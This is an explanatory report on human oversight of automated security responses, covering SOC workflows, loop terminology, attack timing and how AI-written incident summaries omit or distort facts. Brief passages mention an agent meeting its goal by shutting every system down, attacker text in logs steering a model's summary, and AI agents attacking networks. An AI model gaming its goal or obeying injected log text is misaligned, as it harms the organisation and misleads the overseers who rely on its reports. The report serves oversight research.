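# Human oversight of automated security responses when people see only summaries

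## How automated security response works and where people fit in

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Software now does much of the work that this team once did by hand. An automated response is an action that a program takes without waiting for a person's approval, such as cutting an infected laptop off the office network or disabling an account whose password has been stolen. People remain responsible for the result, but they often learn of it afterwards from an incident summary, a short account by a colleague or another program that they read instead of the underlying records. How much control these readers have depends on what happened before the summary was written.

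A SOC is usually separate from the staff who run the systems it watches. The purpose, according to David S in *To SOC or not to SOC*, a 2023 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is to ensure that the people who manage a service are not the ones who monitor its logs. This separation can mean that analysts, especially outside ones, don't know how a service is built. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four tiers within the team, with work passing from lower to higher: junior analysts sort incoming alerts, a second tier investigates the serious ones, a third handles major incidents and hunts for undetected intruders, and a fourth manages the whole operation.

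### From event to report

Automated security response begins with events. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. Examples include a login or one machine opening a connection to another. Sensors on laptops, servers and firewalls write events into logs, and a program called a SIEM (security information and event management) gathers the logs in one place. These logs can be inconsistent or incomplete. One device labels a field "src_ip" where another uses "sourceAddress", clocks run in different time zones, and some machines send nothing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, the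 machines that manage its user accounts. Events on the other two are missing from the SIEM and from every later stage that relies on it, including the summary.

Rules or models then turn events into alerts. A rule matches a pattern known from earlier attacks. A model raises an alert when a user or machine departs far enough from a baseline of normal activity. This can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but it also flags people who are merely doing something unusual. Either method will miss real attacks if it isn't sensitive enough, and will overwhelm analysts with false alarms if it is too sensitive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre thinks excessive false alarms are the more common problem, because security teams prefer to collect too much.

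The next step is scoring, which SOC staff call triage. NIST lists possible factors: how critical the affected machine is, how the incident affects operations and data, how far the attack has progressed, who seems to be behind it, and how easily the organisation could recover. Because there are so many events, NIST also tells organisations to use software to filter them down to a subset suitable for human review. So people see only a selection of events even in a SOC where no software acts on its own, and a summary is the last of several steps that reduce what they see.

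Then a person or a program chooses an action and carries it out. Most incidents call for some containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) programs can quarantine a system, block network traffic or revoke a user's credentials. NIST also gives the option of moving a compromised machine to an isolated network for repair. It lists disabling a breached account under eradication, the clean-up after containment, but disabling the account also stops whoever stole it from going further, so it belongs under both. NIST says organisations should consider automatic containment, but it recommends letting incident handlers choose and perform containment by hand, either instead of the software or alongside it.

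The last task is documentation. NIST recommends that the response team track each incident's status, including a summary, the state of every assigned action and the next steps; update senior leadership regularly on major incidents; and write an after-action report when recovery ends.

### Rules, playbooks and agents

Software can choose its action in quite different ways, and for oversight the difference lies in how much a person could have known beforehand.

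A firewall block is the simplest automated response. The rule names an address or a type of traffic, and the firewall drops whatever matches, so anyone who can read the rule knows what it will do.

A playbook is a sequence of response steps that people wrote in advance for a given kind of alert. If there is a sign of stolen credentials, it might disable the account, isolate every machine the account has logged in to, and open a ticket for the morning shift. A manager can read the playbook but can't tell from the text its reach, meaning the number of machines, accounts or services that one action affects. "Every machine the account has logged in to" could mean one laptop or half the company's machines. A sensible playbook also doesn't help if the alert behind it is wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that badly configured software may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident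 and isolate it, disrupting services. The centre's edition for executives adds the risk that automated actions get in the way of the human responders.

People set an AI agent's goal and the actions it can take, and the agent chooses which to take, and in what order, during the incident. Some agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulation that scores each attempt. It is hard to design a score that captures what people want. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of an agent with the goal of keeping malware off all systems, which could meet it by turning every system off. Other agents are language models with external tools, such as a log search or a command that isolates a machine. With either kind, a manager who had read everything in advance could know which actions were possible but not which ones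 the agent would take.

### From blocked connections to AI agents

Automatic blocking dates back to at least 2001, when NIST's *Intrusion Detection Systems* described products that broke an attacker's connection by injecting reset packets, or reconfigured routers and firewalls to refuse traffic from the attacker's apparent address. Many commercial products of the time only alerted a person, through an on-screen window or a pager message, and left the response to them. NIST asked for human control and supervision of counter-attacks on an intruder's machine in particular. It advised against such attacks, partly because intruders often use false addresses, which would direct the counter-attack at someone innocent. By 2007, systems that identify and stop incidents had become essential in nearly every organisation (NIST, 2007). Playbook software later combined individual blocking actions into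 sequences that could run across accounts, laptops and network equipment.

The boldest public test of machines without people came on 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge there, and DARPA (2016) described it as the first hacking tournament in the world with only machines as players. Over 100 teams had entered and seven remained. Each had built a system that had to find flaws in software no one had analysed before, patch them within seconds, and discover its opponents' weaknesses before the opponents did. The teams themselves could only watch. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or one about every six minutes. (DARPA's own pages give more than eight hours in one place and nearly twelve in another.)

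According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page, systems were scored on protecting machines, scanning the network for vulnerabilities, and keeping software working correctly. A system that made a program safe by breaking it would rightly have scored badly on the last of these. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, although it crashed more than halfway through the contest, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. Mayhem then entered a contest against human experts and finished last, much as DARPA's programme manager had predicted.

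The final showed that machines could find and repair flaws in an unfamiliar program without anyone approving the repair. It is weaker evidence about live networks, because it ran on an isolated network built for the purpose, where a bad patch hurt no customers. Although people took no part during play, CSET does not regard the competitors as especially autonomous, because they used almost no machine learning and humans had prescribed most of their techniques beforehand.

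CSET sets a higher bar for autonomous cyber defence. Such systems must harden a network, detect intrusions, respond and recover without direct human tasking, and they must devise their own courses of action. A NATO workshop took up the idea in 2017, and defence laboratories in several countries later built small simulated networks to train such agents. In the second round of CAGE, for example, a competition on an Australian simulator, the network had thirteen computers and the defending agent had 158 possible actions, of which the winner considered 36. CSET, whose material runs to 2023, found no autonomous system in operational use. That finding is now several years old, and it did not cover simple automatic blocking, which had been on the market for two decades by then.

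Most AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are built on language models. Habibzadeh and colleagues report experiments in which language-model agents matched or beat extensively trained agents at making sequences of decisions. If that carries over to security work, an organisation could skip the long training in a simulated network, but their survey covers academic studies and gives little evidence about what companies run at night. Vectra AI's *Incident Response Automation* describes a market moving from standalone playbook products towards AI agents. Vectra sells security software, so this is one vendor's view of where its customers are going.

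### In, on and out of the loop

CSET notes that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step, but some of the actions available to it are drastic, such as permanently wiping a user's computer. The human's role is usually described as being in, on or out of "the loop", and these terms are clearest when they are used to state what the person can still change.

With a human in the loop, the software waits for a person to approve an action, so that person decides whether it happens at all. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action, changing how far it goes and how long it lasts. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve, stop or reverse the action in time to matter. People can then change only how later incidents are handled, by rewriting the rules, narrowing the software's permissions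 or switching it off.

These labels fit actions better than they fit people or products. During one shift, the same analyst may be in the loop for wiping a laptop, on the loop for isolating it, and out of the loop for the thousands of connections the firewall refused that hour. A job description doesn't settle which label applies, either. Someone who has full power to reverse an action but first hears of it five hours later is on the loop only for the effects that can still be reversed. If the action disconnected a server, that person can reconnect it but can't undo the five hours of downtime.

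CSET expects people to stop doing detailed tasks and to work as "choreographers, examiners, coaches and auditors". Most of that work happens before or after an incident. Beforehand, people direct the software mainly by granting it standing authority, which is permission to take stated actions under stated conditions. CSET observes that companies rather than policymakers currently decide how much authority to grant.

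CSET also set out what such systems would have to offer in return. From interviews with 23 experts in government, industry, research and law it drew six requirements for a trustworthy system. Some concern the machinery: it should adapt as threats change, resist theft and tampering, and still work in a real network that differs from the one it trained in. The rest are owed more directly to the operators:

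- **Observability:** the system gives operators enough data, in enough detail, for an accurate and current picture of the situation, along with measures of its own performance.
- **Directability:** operators can redirect the system or terminate it if they need to.
- **Auditability:** the system generates and archives a record of its decisions, its actions and the reasons for them, so that people can review them later and check that they were lawful and proportionate.

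These six aims for designers set no thresholds, and they are weakest on timing. A stop button formally meets the directability aim even if the operator presses it too late. Auditability is the only aim that CSET explicitly words for cases where events outpace human capacity, and it helps only if someone later reads the record.

### Nine seconds at 02:14

In an invented incident, an attacker with a stolen administrator account begins spreading through a company's network at 02:14:00. By 02:14:09, software has disabled the account and cut off 40 machines, including two uninfected order-processing servers. At 07:30, the company's security manager reads a five-sentence summary of the night.

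Nobody approved anything in those nine seconds, so nobody was in the loop. The manager has the authority to reconnect the two servers, which looks like a human on the loop on an organisation chart, but more than five hours have passed and reconnecting them won't recover any orders lost in that time. It is unclear what the manager oversaw. They may have approved the playbook months earlier with a handful of laptops in mind, or an agent may have chosen the 40 machines without a playbook. If the five-sentence summary leaves out the order-processing servers and mentions only that the software contained an attack, the manager has no reason to reconnect anything.

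## When a person can still intervene

A person can prevent a harm only by finishing before it happens. Software has to detect the attack, the news has to reach someone, and that person has to read it, decide what to do and do it. If the clock for the harm and the clock for the response start at the same moment, the condition is:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{notify}} + t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

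Notification time runs from the alert until a person opens it, including any time the alert sits in a queue or the person is asleep. Acting includes reaching whoever controls the affected machine. Speeding up one step, such as reading, helps only if it brings the total time below the time to harm.

The 02:14 incident involves two harms to prevent, one from the attacker and one from the software's response. Suppose software pages the company's on-call analyst as soon as it detects the attack, and that the attacker, if not stopped, would have wiped the company's backups at 02:20. The times below are also assumptions, except for 07:30, when the manager opens the summary.

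| Step | On-call analyst | Security manager |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Notify | 5 minutes | 5 hours 16 minutes |
| Read | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Decide | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Act | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Finished at | 02:25 | 07:36 |

The analyst finishes five minutes after the backups are gone. Even if the summary took no time to read, the analyst would finish no earlier than 02:24. The software finishes containment at 02:14:09, but if it had to wait for the analyst's approval, the company would lose its backups.

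The two order-processing servers go offline at 02:14:09, and the company loses orders every minute until someone reconnects them, so intervening late still helps. At an assumed two orders a minute, the company loses about 22 orders if the analyst reconnects the servers at 02:25 and about 644 if the manager does it at 07:36. An analyst who is too slow to stop the attack can therefore still prevent nearly all the damage from the automated response, provided the message mentions the servers. The analyst still needs the four minutes to decide, because reconnecting an infected server could restart the attack.

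### Six hundred actions a day

That calculation assumes the analyst has nothing else to look at. If software takes 600 actions a day and a person needs six minutes to review each one, review takes 60 hours a day, or 7.5 eight-hour shifts.

Bursts of disconnections lengthen the delay before a person can intervene. A single reviewer who took the 40 disconnections of 02:14 one at a time would need four hours, and any approval for the last machine would come after 06:00. Volume therefore adds to the notification time of every item in the queue. The reviewer could finish in minutes by treating all 40 as one decision, but would then probably not consider the order-processing servers separately.

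Surveys of real workloads mostly count alerts rather than actions. *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (TechSpective, 2026) describes a study, sponsored by the AI security vendor Crogl, in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%. That is about 229 investigations per person per day, or roughly two minutes each if all seven worked eight hours and did nothing else. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and an average of about 75 minutes for a thorough investigation. Kohgadai is director of product marketing at Prophet Security, which also sells AI for SOCs. The two times are too far apart to describe the same activity, so "investigated" presumably covers anything from a glance to a proper inquiry.

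Both surveys found many alerts that nobody looked at. In Kohgadai's survey the average organisation left about 28% uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to involve a risk to customer data, uptime or the business. Forty percent had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they had too few people to investigate its alerts. Counts of uninvestigated alerts leave out those that a disabled rule would have raised.

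Summaries shorten only the reading. Suppose a reviewer spends two of the six minutes reading logs and four making a judgement. A summary that takes ten seconds to read cuts the daily total from 60 hours to just under 42. If reading took no time, 40 hours would remain, which is still five full shifts. Reviewers would spend those hours working out whether each alert was right, whether the business can do without the machine overnight, and whether another department has to agree. A careful reviewer also has to check some of the summary against the logs, which reduces the time saved.

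AI users in Kohgadai's survey reported that AI had cut investigation time by about a third on average. The figure is self-reported and comes from a vendor, but even if it is accurate, 40 of the 60 hours would remain.

### How fast attacks move

Almost all published figures on attack speed come from companies that sell protection against attacks, and each company measures its own cases. The companies also start and stop timing at different points, which is easy to miss after the figures have been repeated a few times.

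The most quoted measure is breakout time, which CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) defines as the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another system. In the press release for that report, CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. It calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes the year before. The company sells the Falcon security platform and draws on its own threat hunters and analysts. The release omits the median and the number of intrusions behind the average, so it is hard to know how typical 29 minutes is.

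ReliaQuest's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes, reasonably close to CrowdStrike's. But its fastest case took four minutes, about nine times as long as CrowdStrike's fastest, so the fastest case is a poor guide to ordinary attacks. ReliaQuest, which sells AI-driven security operations, also claims that automation can contain a threat within 4 minutes, against "up to 16 hours" by hand, but this compares a good result for its product with a bad one for people.

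An on-call analyst who needs 11 minutes would beat a 29-minute breakout if the alert fired immediately. Many teams are slower. In Kohgadai's survey, alerts waited a median of 23 minutes before an analyst picked them up, which is most of the 29 minutes, and the mean wait was 55 minutes.

People have more time to prevent data theft. The headline of Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), that attacks are now four times faster, is based on only the fastest 25% of intrusions. Those reached the stage of copying data out in 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's copy of the press release, *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). The other three quarters took longer. Palo Alto Networks, another seller of security products, drew on more than 750 of its own incident response cases.

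Mandiant's 22-second figure is the one most open to misreading. Mandiant is Google Cloud's incident response business, and its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers its 2025 investigations. The figure is the median time between one criminal group's break-in and a second group gaining access, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The time is so short because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, and the second group can then start whenever it likes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) adds that hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the investigations, and that in one of them about 70 minutes passed before the second group's first hands-on activity, time in which an analyst could have done a good deal.

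The time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation also limits how long people can take to approve a patch. According to Help Net Security, Google's analysts measured this time at an average of 63 days in 2018 and -1 day in 2024, and estimated it at -7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attackers were, on average, exploiting flaws before a patch existed, so no approval process could be quick enough. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) looked at flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration of the attack. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike saw came within 48 hours of the demonstration. Not all such early activity is intrusion. For one Linux flaw, about 94% of the first day's events related to testing with the public code.

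VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) suggests the opposite. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, examined 495 flaws that it added to its list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of them on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93% in 2025. For about 61%, according to VulnCheck's table, the first evidence of exploitation came more than a month after publication. Both results can be right because CrowdStrike counts attacks, many of which may target the same flaw, while VulnCheck counts each flaw once. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from another security vendor, reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, but that partly depends on how quickly officials update the list. People still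 have weeks to consider many patches, though probably not those for the flaws attackers most want to exploit.

### The dispute over "machine speed"

At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said that a human in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", meaning an attack by AI agents. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports him as saying that breakout times had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds. The 30-second figure fits CrowdStrike's single fastest case and is similar to the hand-off time from Google's Mandiant, but CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest published averages of around half an hour.

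Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, made a better argument on the same panel, one that depended less on speed. She said that people can't review everything because "it's just not going to scale", and that they should move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The 60 hours of daily review support her argument even if attackers never get any faster.

Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said that his company already leaves people out in some cases where it has "100% certainty" that a pattern is harmful. But certainty about an attack doesn't guarantee the right response, because software can correctly identify a stolen account and still cut off two servers that a company needs.

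Infosecurity Magazine reports that Joe Slowik of the security company Dataminr made a related argument at the Infosecurity Europe conference in June, saying that human-in-the-loop processes "just don't adapt to new adversary timescales". His example was React2Shell, a vulnerability that attackers exploited within hours, when a SOC without AI might have needed days to compile a report on it. This is mostly an argument for faster reading. Slowik expects people to keep making the decisions with AI's help, so he is less opposed to human approval than the quotation suggests.

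Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks "machine speed" is marketing. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, he points out that self-spreading attacks are old. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. Nobody could have approved responses to Slammer one machine at a time either. Hutchins also notes that CrowdStrike's graph shows breakout times falling since 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and that the company offers little evidence that AI caused the recent part of the fall. Mandiant has a commercial interest in the opposite view, but it also does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

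The trend's early start doesn't rule out AI speeding it up later. Hutchins has less evidence about what AI attackers can do. He cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over an undefended simulated network in three of ten attempts. The test gave no timings, so it doesn't show how fast AI attackers work. Stronger models have also appeared since.

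MalwareTech is more convincing on what happens after an alert. The 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to containment, and in many organisations the security operations centre doesn't control containment. Other departments decide what to shut down, which can take days. He observes that if this decision takes 30 minutes, the average attacker is still faster than the response, even when an AI sorts the alerts in milliseconds.

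Hutchins wants alerts that are rarely wrong, such as those for the theft of passwords from a machine's memory, to trigger an immediate quarantine and account lockout, which ordinary security software can do without generative AI. He and Khalfan therefore agree that some actions shouldn't wait for a person's approval. An organisation decides which ones when it sets limits beforehand. They disagree about whether AI is needed, which matters for oversight because a manager can read a fixed rule in advance. Hutchins justifies acting immediately by arguing that you can always reconnect a machine but "you can't un-ransom a network". That seems right for one employee's laptop, but it is less persuasive for a server that loses two orders a minute while it is disconnected.

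Much of this argument concerns single steps in an attack, but whole attacks usually last far longer. Sophos (2026) studied 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84% of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median dwell time, measured from the start of malicious activity to its detection (Help Net Security, *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours*, 2026), was three days. In Mandiant's cases, which include more long-term espionage, the median was 14 days. Even the July 2026 intrusion by AI agents into the AI company Hugging Face lasted days. A person who is too late to stop an attacker from reaching a second machine can therefore still have days to stop the ransomware.

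Those days are useful only if somebody knows about the attack, and dwell time is by definition the time before defenders detect it. Attackers also choose hours when people take longest to reach. Sophos found that they deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Mandiant advises treating routine malware alerts as signs that a second group of attackers is about to arrive. This would give people an earlier start but add to a queue they already can't clear.

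### What SOCs let software do unapproved

In practice, most SOCs are more cautious than the RSAC panel. In Kohgadai's 2026 survey for Prophet Security, 57% of teams using AI had a person review every verdict (the AI's conclusion about whether an alert is a real attack). Forty-three percent let AI carry out low-risk actions by itself, including 13% that also allow medium-risk ones. Another 44% let AI recommend actions for a person to execute, and 13% limit it to sorting alerts. No respondent allowed full autonomy without supervision. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* cites the survey but reports that "only 30% auto-execute even low-risk actions", which omits the 13% that also allow medium-risk actions.

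These percentages cover only the teams that already run AI, about 100 of the 250 respondents (40%). Across the whole sample, roughly 17% let AI act on its own. The 57% is the share of AI-using teams that require a review before they close an alert, not the share of actions that people approve. On one of those teams, software could isolate a machine at 02:14 and leave the verdict for someone to review at 09:00.

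When Darktrace, another vendor, asked a similar question, 14% of security professionals said AI could act independently in their SOC, including some remediation, while 70% said it could act with human approval and 13% said it only made recommendations. AI can't have meant the same thing in both surveys, even though the 14% is close to the 17%. Only 2% of Darktrace's respondents said AI played no role in decisions, whereas 60% of Kohgadai's weren't running it yet. A team asked about AI could also easily leave out its firewall rules and older playbooks.

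Some security leaders have chosen not to hand over control yet. In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), David Boda of Nationwide Building Society says he wouldn't let an agent lead his defences today, but wants to make it possible in future. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk told the same outlet that firms should log AI decisions, have a person check whether they would have made the same ones, and remove the person as agreement nears 100%. Few teams are near that point, since only 30% of AI users in Kohgadai's survey said that AI verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time. At 90% agreement, a SOC with 600 verdicts a day would have 60 disagreements a day, and the analyst may be wrong in some of them.

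People in the same line of work also disagree about how much autonomy the software has. In Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, 18% of executives said that AI in their SOC had high autonomy, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how much of the latest technology their organisations have deployed. The gap may instead exist because the two groups work at different companies, but if Darktrace is right, many of the people who approve these systems don't know how autonomous the systems are.

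## How an incident becomes a summary, and what is lost

Before anyone writes the security manager's 07:30 summary, software filters, groups and rates the night's events, and each step uses only what the previous one passed on. Even a careful writer may leave out the two order-processing servers, because nothing in the material they receive shows that the servers were healthy.

### Before anyone writes a word

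*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) describes a research system that handles every step from collecting sensor data to producing the finished report. It uses sensors on the network and on each machine, where they record events such as which programs start and which files they open. These records are detailed, but a login to the administrator's account looks the same whether the administrator or a thief typed the password. The logs also don't show what a server is for.

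Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed 15 practitioners who write, review or receive SOC reports, and several complained about this last gap. One said that, depending on a machine's role, the priority and meaning of an alert "can change completely". Another often couldn't tell whether an alert was false without knowing the role. So the fact that two of the 40 machines process orders may be missing before anything is summarized, because the software has it only if somebody has recorded it in an inventory that the software consults.

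Filtering comes next, and a mistake at this stage can remove an entire incident. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 135 network traffic alerts, 55 from actual attacks and 80 false, and asked the models to tell them apart. GPT-5 recognised every false alarm but dismissed three attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed only one attack but mistook seven false alarms for real ones. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, mistook 34 false alarms for real ones.

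The two stronger models did well, although the traffic came from public collections of well-known kinds of attack. An analyst who gets a false alarm loses some time and then corrects it, but a dismissed attack produces no incident, so nobody gets a summary of it. A busy SOC may still prefer the model that dismisses more. With 4,330 alerts a day, the average in the Crogl survey, and nearly all of them false, analysts would get about 380 false alarms a day at Claude's error rate.

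Software then groups the remaining events that appear related. DeepFaith builds a graph that links each program, file and network connection to the ones it acted on. In the paper's worked example, a script on an office workstation reads a password file, another program uses stolen credentials to run commands on a database server, and the graph joins these events into a single chain. A missed link would make one attack look like two minor oddities, while a false link would make innocent activity look like part of the attack. For example, if the real administrator had logged in to the two order-processing servers the afternoon before, software that groups events by account would count both servers as compromised, and every later step would build on that error.

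The graph is usually still too large to describe, so DeepFaith's explanation module picks out the part that best accounts for the software's decision, along with the most important timestamps. This removes the ordinary activity around any attack. But a selection meant to explain a decision may well leave out evidence against it, such as the lack of any suspicious program on the two servers.

The software also has to estimate the stage and severity of an incident. In the worked example, DeepFaith gives a 78% probability to lateral movement (the attacker moving from one machine to another), 3% to there being no attack, and 19% to the five other stages together. A summary that reports only "lateral movement" omits the other 22%. Severity is harder to estimate than the stage because it depends on the business. A stolen administrator account and 40 affected machines would get a high rating on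 technical grounds. The halted orders might get no rating, because the software's own action caused the outage and its rules are written to detect attackers.

### Errors in the writing

Even a filtered incident can be too long for a language model to read at once. Jajodia and colleagues built an agent that investigates incidents with forensic tools. When a tool returned more text than a set limit, for example 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent split the output into segments. The model summarised the first segment, read the second together with that summary, wrote a new summary, and repeated this to the end. If the model leaves out a detail that looks unimportant early on, every later summary can lack it too. The administrator's afternoon login would look routine in the first segment because the attack that made it important would not appear until the fifth.

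For older models this method was still much better than none. Without it, GPT-4o ran out of room in 11 of 25 incidents. GPT-5 can read far more at once and never ran out, so its results are better evidence of the effect of summarising itself. With summaries, its average score rose from 65% to 76% on memory dumps and from 82% to 88% on network captures, where logs are long. On malware it fell from 77% to 76%, which could easily be chance. Compressing long logs therefore seems to help a model find the relevant information, at least when the summariser is given a specific question, as the agent's was each time. Someone who asks for a summary of last night's events often hasn't said what they need to know.

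A model can also put correct events in the wrong order. If the software disabled the stolen account before it disconnected the last 20 machines, the manager might reasonably ask whether those 20 disconnections were necessary, but would have no reason to ask if the summary reversed the two steps. Even with the order right, a model can imply a false cause by changing "the servers went offline after the attack began" to "the attack took the servers offline". "Probably" also tends to be one of the first words cut when a text has to be short.

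Logs contain text that attackers chose. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models can fail to separate untrusted content from their instructions. An attacker may therefore be able to influence a model's summary of those logs.

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, measured how often machine-written summaries of real incidents go wrong. Six of the seven authors work at Google. Their experiments involved 18 security analysts and 50 incidents, and concentrated on the last step of an investigation, summarising the findings for stakeholders, auditors and lawyers. When language models did this alone, they omitted critical details in 35% of cases and introduced factual errors in 42%. Some cases may have had both faults, so the share with at least one was between 42% and 77%.

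When analysts and models wrote together, the analysts needed less effort and the summaries became more readable and consistent. The study appeared in August 2025, so its models are more than a year old and current ones may well do better. Still, it shows that finishing the investigation first isn't enough to make the summary reliable. Phan and colleagues cite it as a reason to let language models describe verified evidence but not reason about an attack on their own.

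### Faithfulness and coverage

Kramer and colleagues' two percentages correspond to a summary's faithfulness and coverage. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's claims that the evidence supports, and coverage is the share of the information the overseer needs that appears in the summary.

Phan and colleagues define faithfulness for a report $y$ and a body of evidence $\mathcal{E}$. Their system breaks the report into single claims, $\phi(y)$, and draws up a list of facts from the evidence, $\psi(\mathcal{E})$. It then counts the claims that match a fact and divides by the number of claims:

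$$F(y,\mathcal{E}) = \frac{1}{|\phi(y)|}\sum_{c \in \phi(y)} \mathbf{1}[c \in \psi(\mathcal{E})]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. Coverage needs a different list, the set $N$ of facts that the overseer needs:

$$C(y,N) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } N \text{ that } y \text{ conveys}}{|N|}$$

Suppose the security manager needs 12 facts about the 02:14 incident and the summary conveys six of them.

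| In the summary | Left out |
|---|---|
| An attacker used a stolen administrator account | Two of the 40 machines process orders |
| The attack began to spread at 02:14:00 | Neither of those two was infected |
| Software disabled the account | No person approved the actions |
| Software cut off 40 machines | How sure the software was |
| Containment was complete at 02:14:09 | Nobody knows how the attacker got the password |
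| The backups are intact | Logs from one office are missing |

The summary makes eight claims. Six convey the facts on the left, and the other two give the name of the detection rule and a ticket number, which are of no use to the manager. The evidence supports all eight claims, so faithfulness is 8/8, or 1, but coverage is only 6/12, or 0.5.

A writer can raise faithfulness by writing less. A one-sentence summary scores 1 if the sentence is true, and deleting doubtful claims never lowers the score as long as one supported claim remains. Measuring coverage would reveal the omissions, but coverage counts all facts equally. If the writer added the last four facts on the right and still left out the two about the servers, coverage would rise to 10/12, or 0.83, and the company would keep losing two orders a minute. Someone also has to decide which facts are needed, preferably before the incident.

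### How DeepFaith checks its claims

DeepFaith aims mainly for faithfulness. It first converts the selected evidence into plain text: short statements of which program did what to which file or machine, an ordered list of timestamps, the estimated stage of the attack, and the software's reason for its action. It then prompts the language model to write an incident summary, a timeline and an explanation of the response, and to avoid unsupported claims. The prompt also includes the software's confidence, so that the model can word a 40% guess more cautiously than a 78% one. A separate module then breaks the report into claims and calculates $F$. If the result is below 0.8, the model must rewrite the report.

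Phan and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and did not train it for any of this. Their paper contains a formula that penalises unsupported claims and excessive length, but they describe it as a design objective and approximate it with the prompt, a 256-token limit and the final check.

Phan and colleagues tested DeepFaith on a network with four zones, for office computers, public-facing machines, servers and management. CALDERA, a tool that imitates attackers, ran attacks covering every stage from reconnaissance to data theft, while harmless background activity continued. They compared DeepFaith with three other ways of producing a report from the same software's output. One filled in a fixed template. The second, called "vanilla", gave the same language model the evidence with little preparation and no special rules. The third asked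 the model to reason step by step before writing. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Faithfulness | Invented events | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.72 | 5.2% | 120 |
| Vanilla model | 0.68 | 21.4% | 180 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.75 | 15.8% | 200 |
| DeepFaith | 0.92 | 6.1% | 130 |

Faithfulness rose from 0.68 with the vanilla model to 0.92. The fall in the share of unsupported claims, from 0.32 to 0.08, is the same improvement, because the two numbers always add up to 1. Temporal consistency, a separate measure, is the share of events in the report whose timestamps appear on the list of important ones, and it rose from 0.60 to 0.88. Reasoning step by step helped only a little, bringing faithfulness to 0.75 and temporal consistency to 0.68.

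The experiment graded DeepFaith on the same score that it uses to reject its own drafts, a filter that the other methods didn't have. That accounts for some of the improvement but not most of it. With the final check switched off, faithfulness was 0.86, still far above 0.68. Most of the improvement seems to come from preparing the evidence and instructing the model to stick to it, which works with small models too. Falcon3-7B, about half the size of the original model, reached 0.90.

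The template's faithfulness of 0.72 means that more than a quarter of its claims had no support. This is puzzling because a template copies fields straight from the evidence and should rarely produce an unsupported claim. Its 5.2% rate of invented events is closer to what we would expect. Phan and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two figures, which makes comparisons with the template hard to interpret. The template also had a 22.5% rate of missing critical evidence, presumably because a fixed form has no field for whatever was unusual about an incident.

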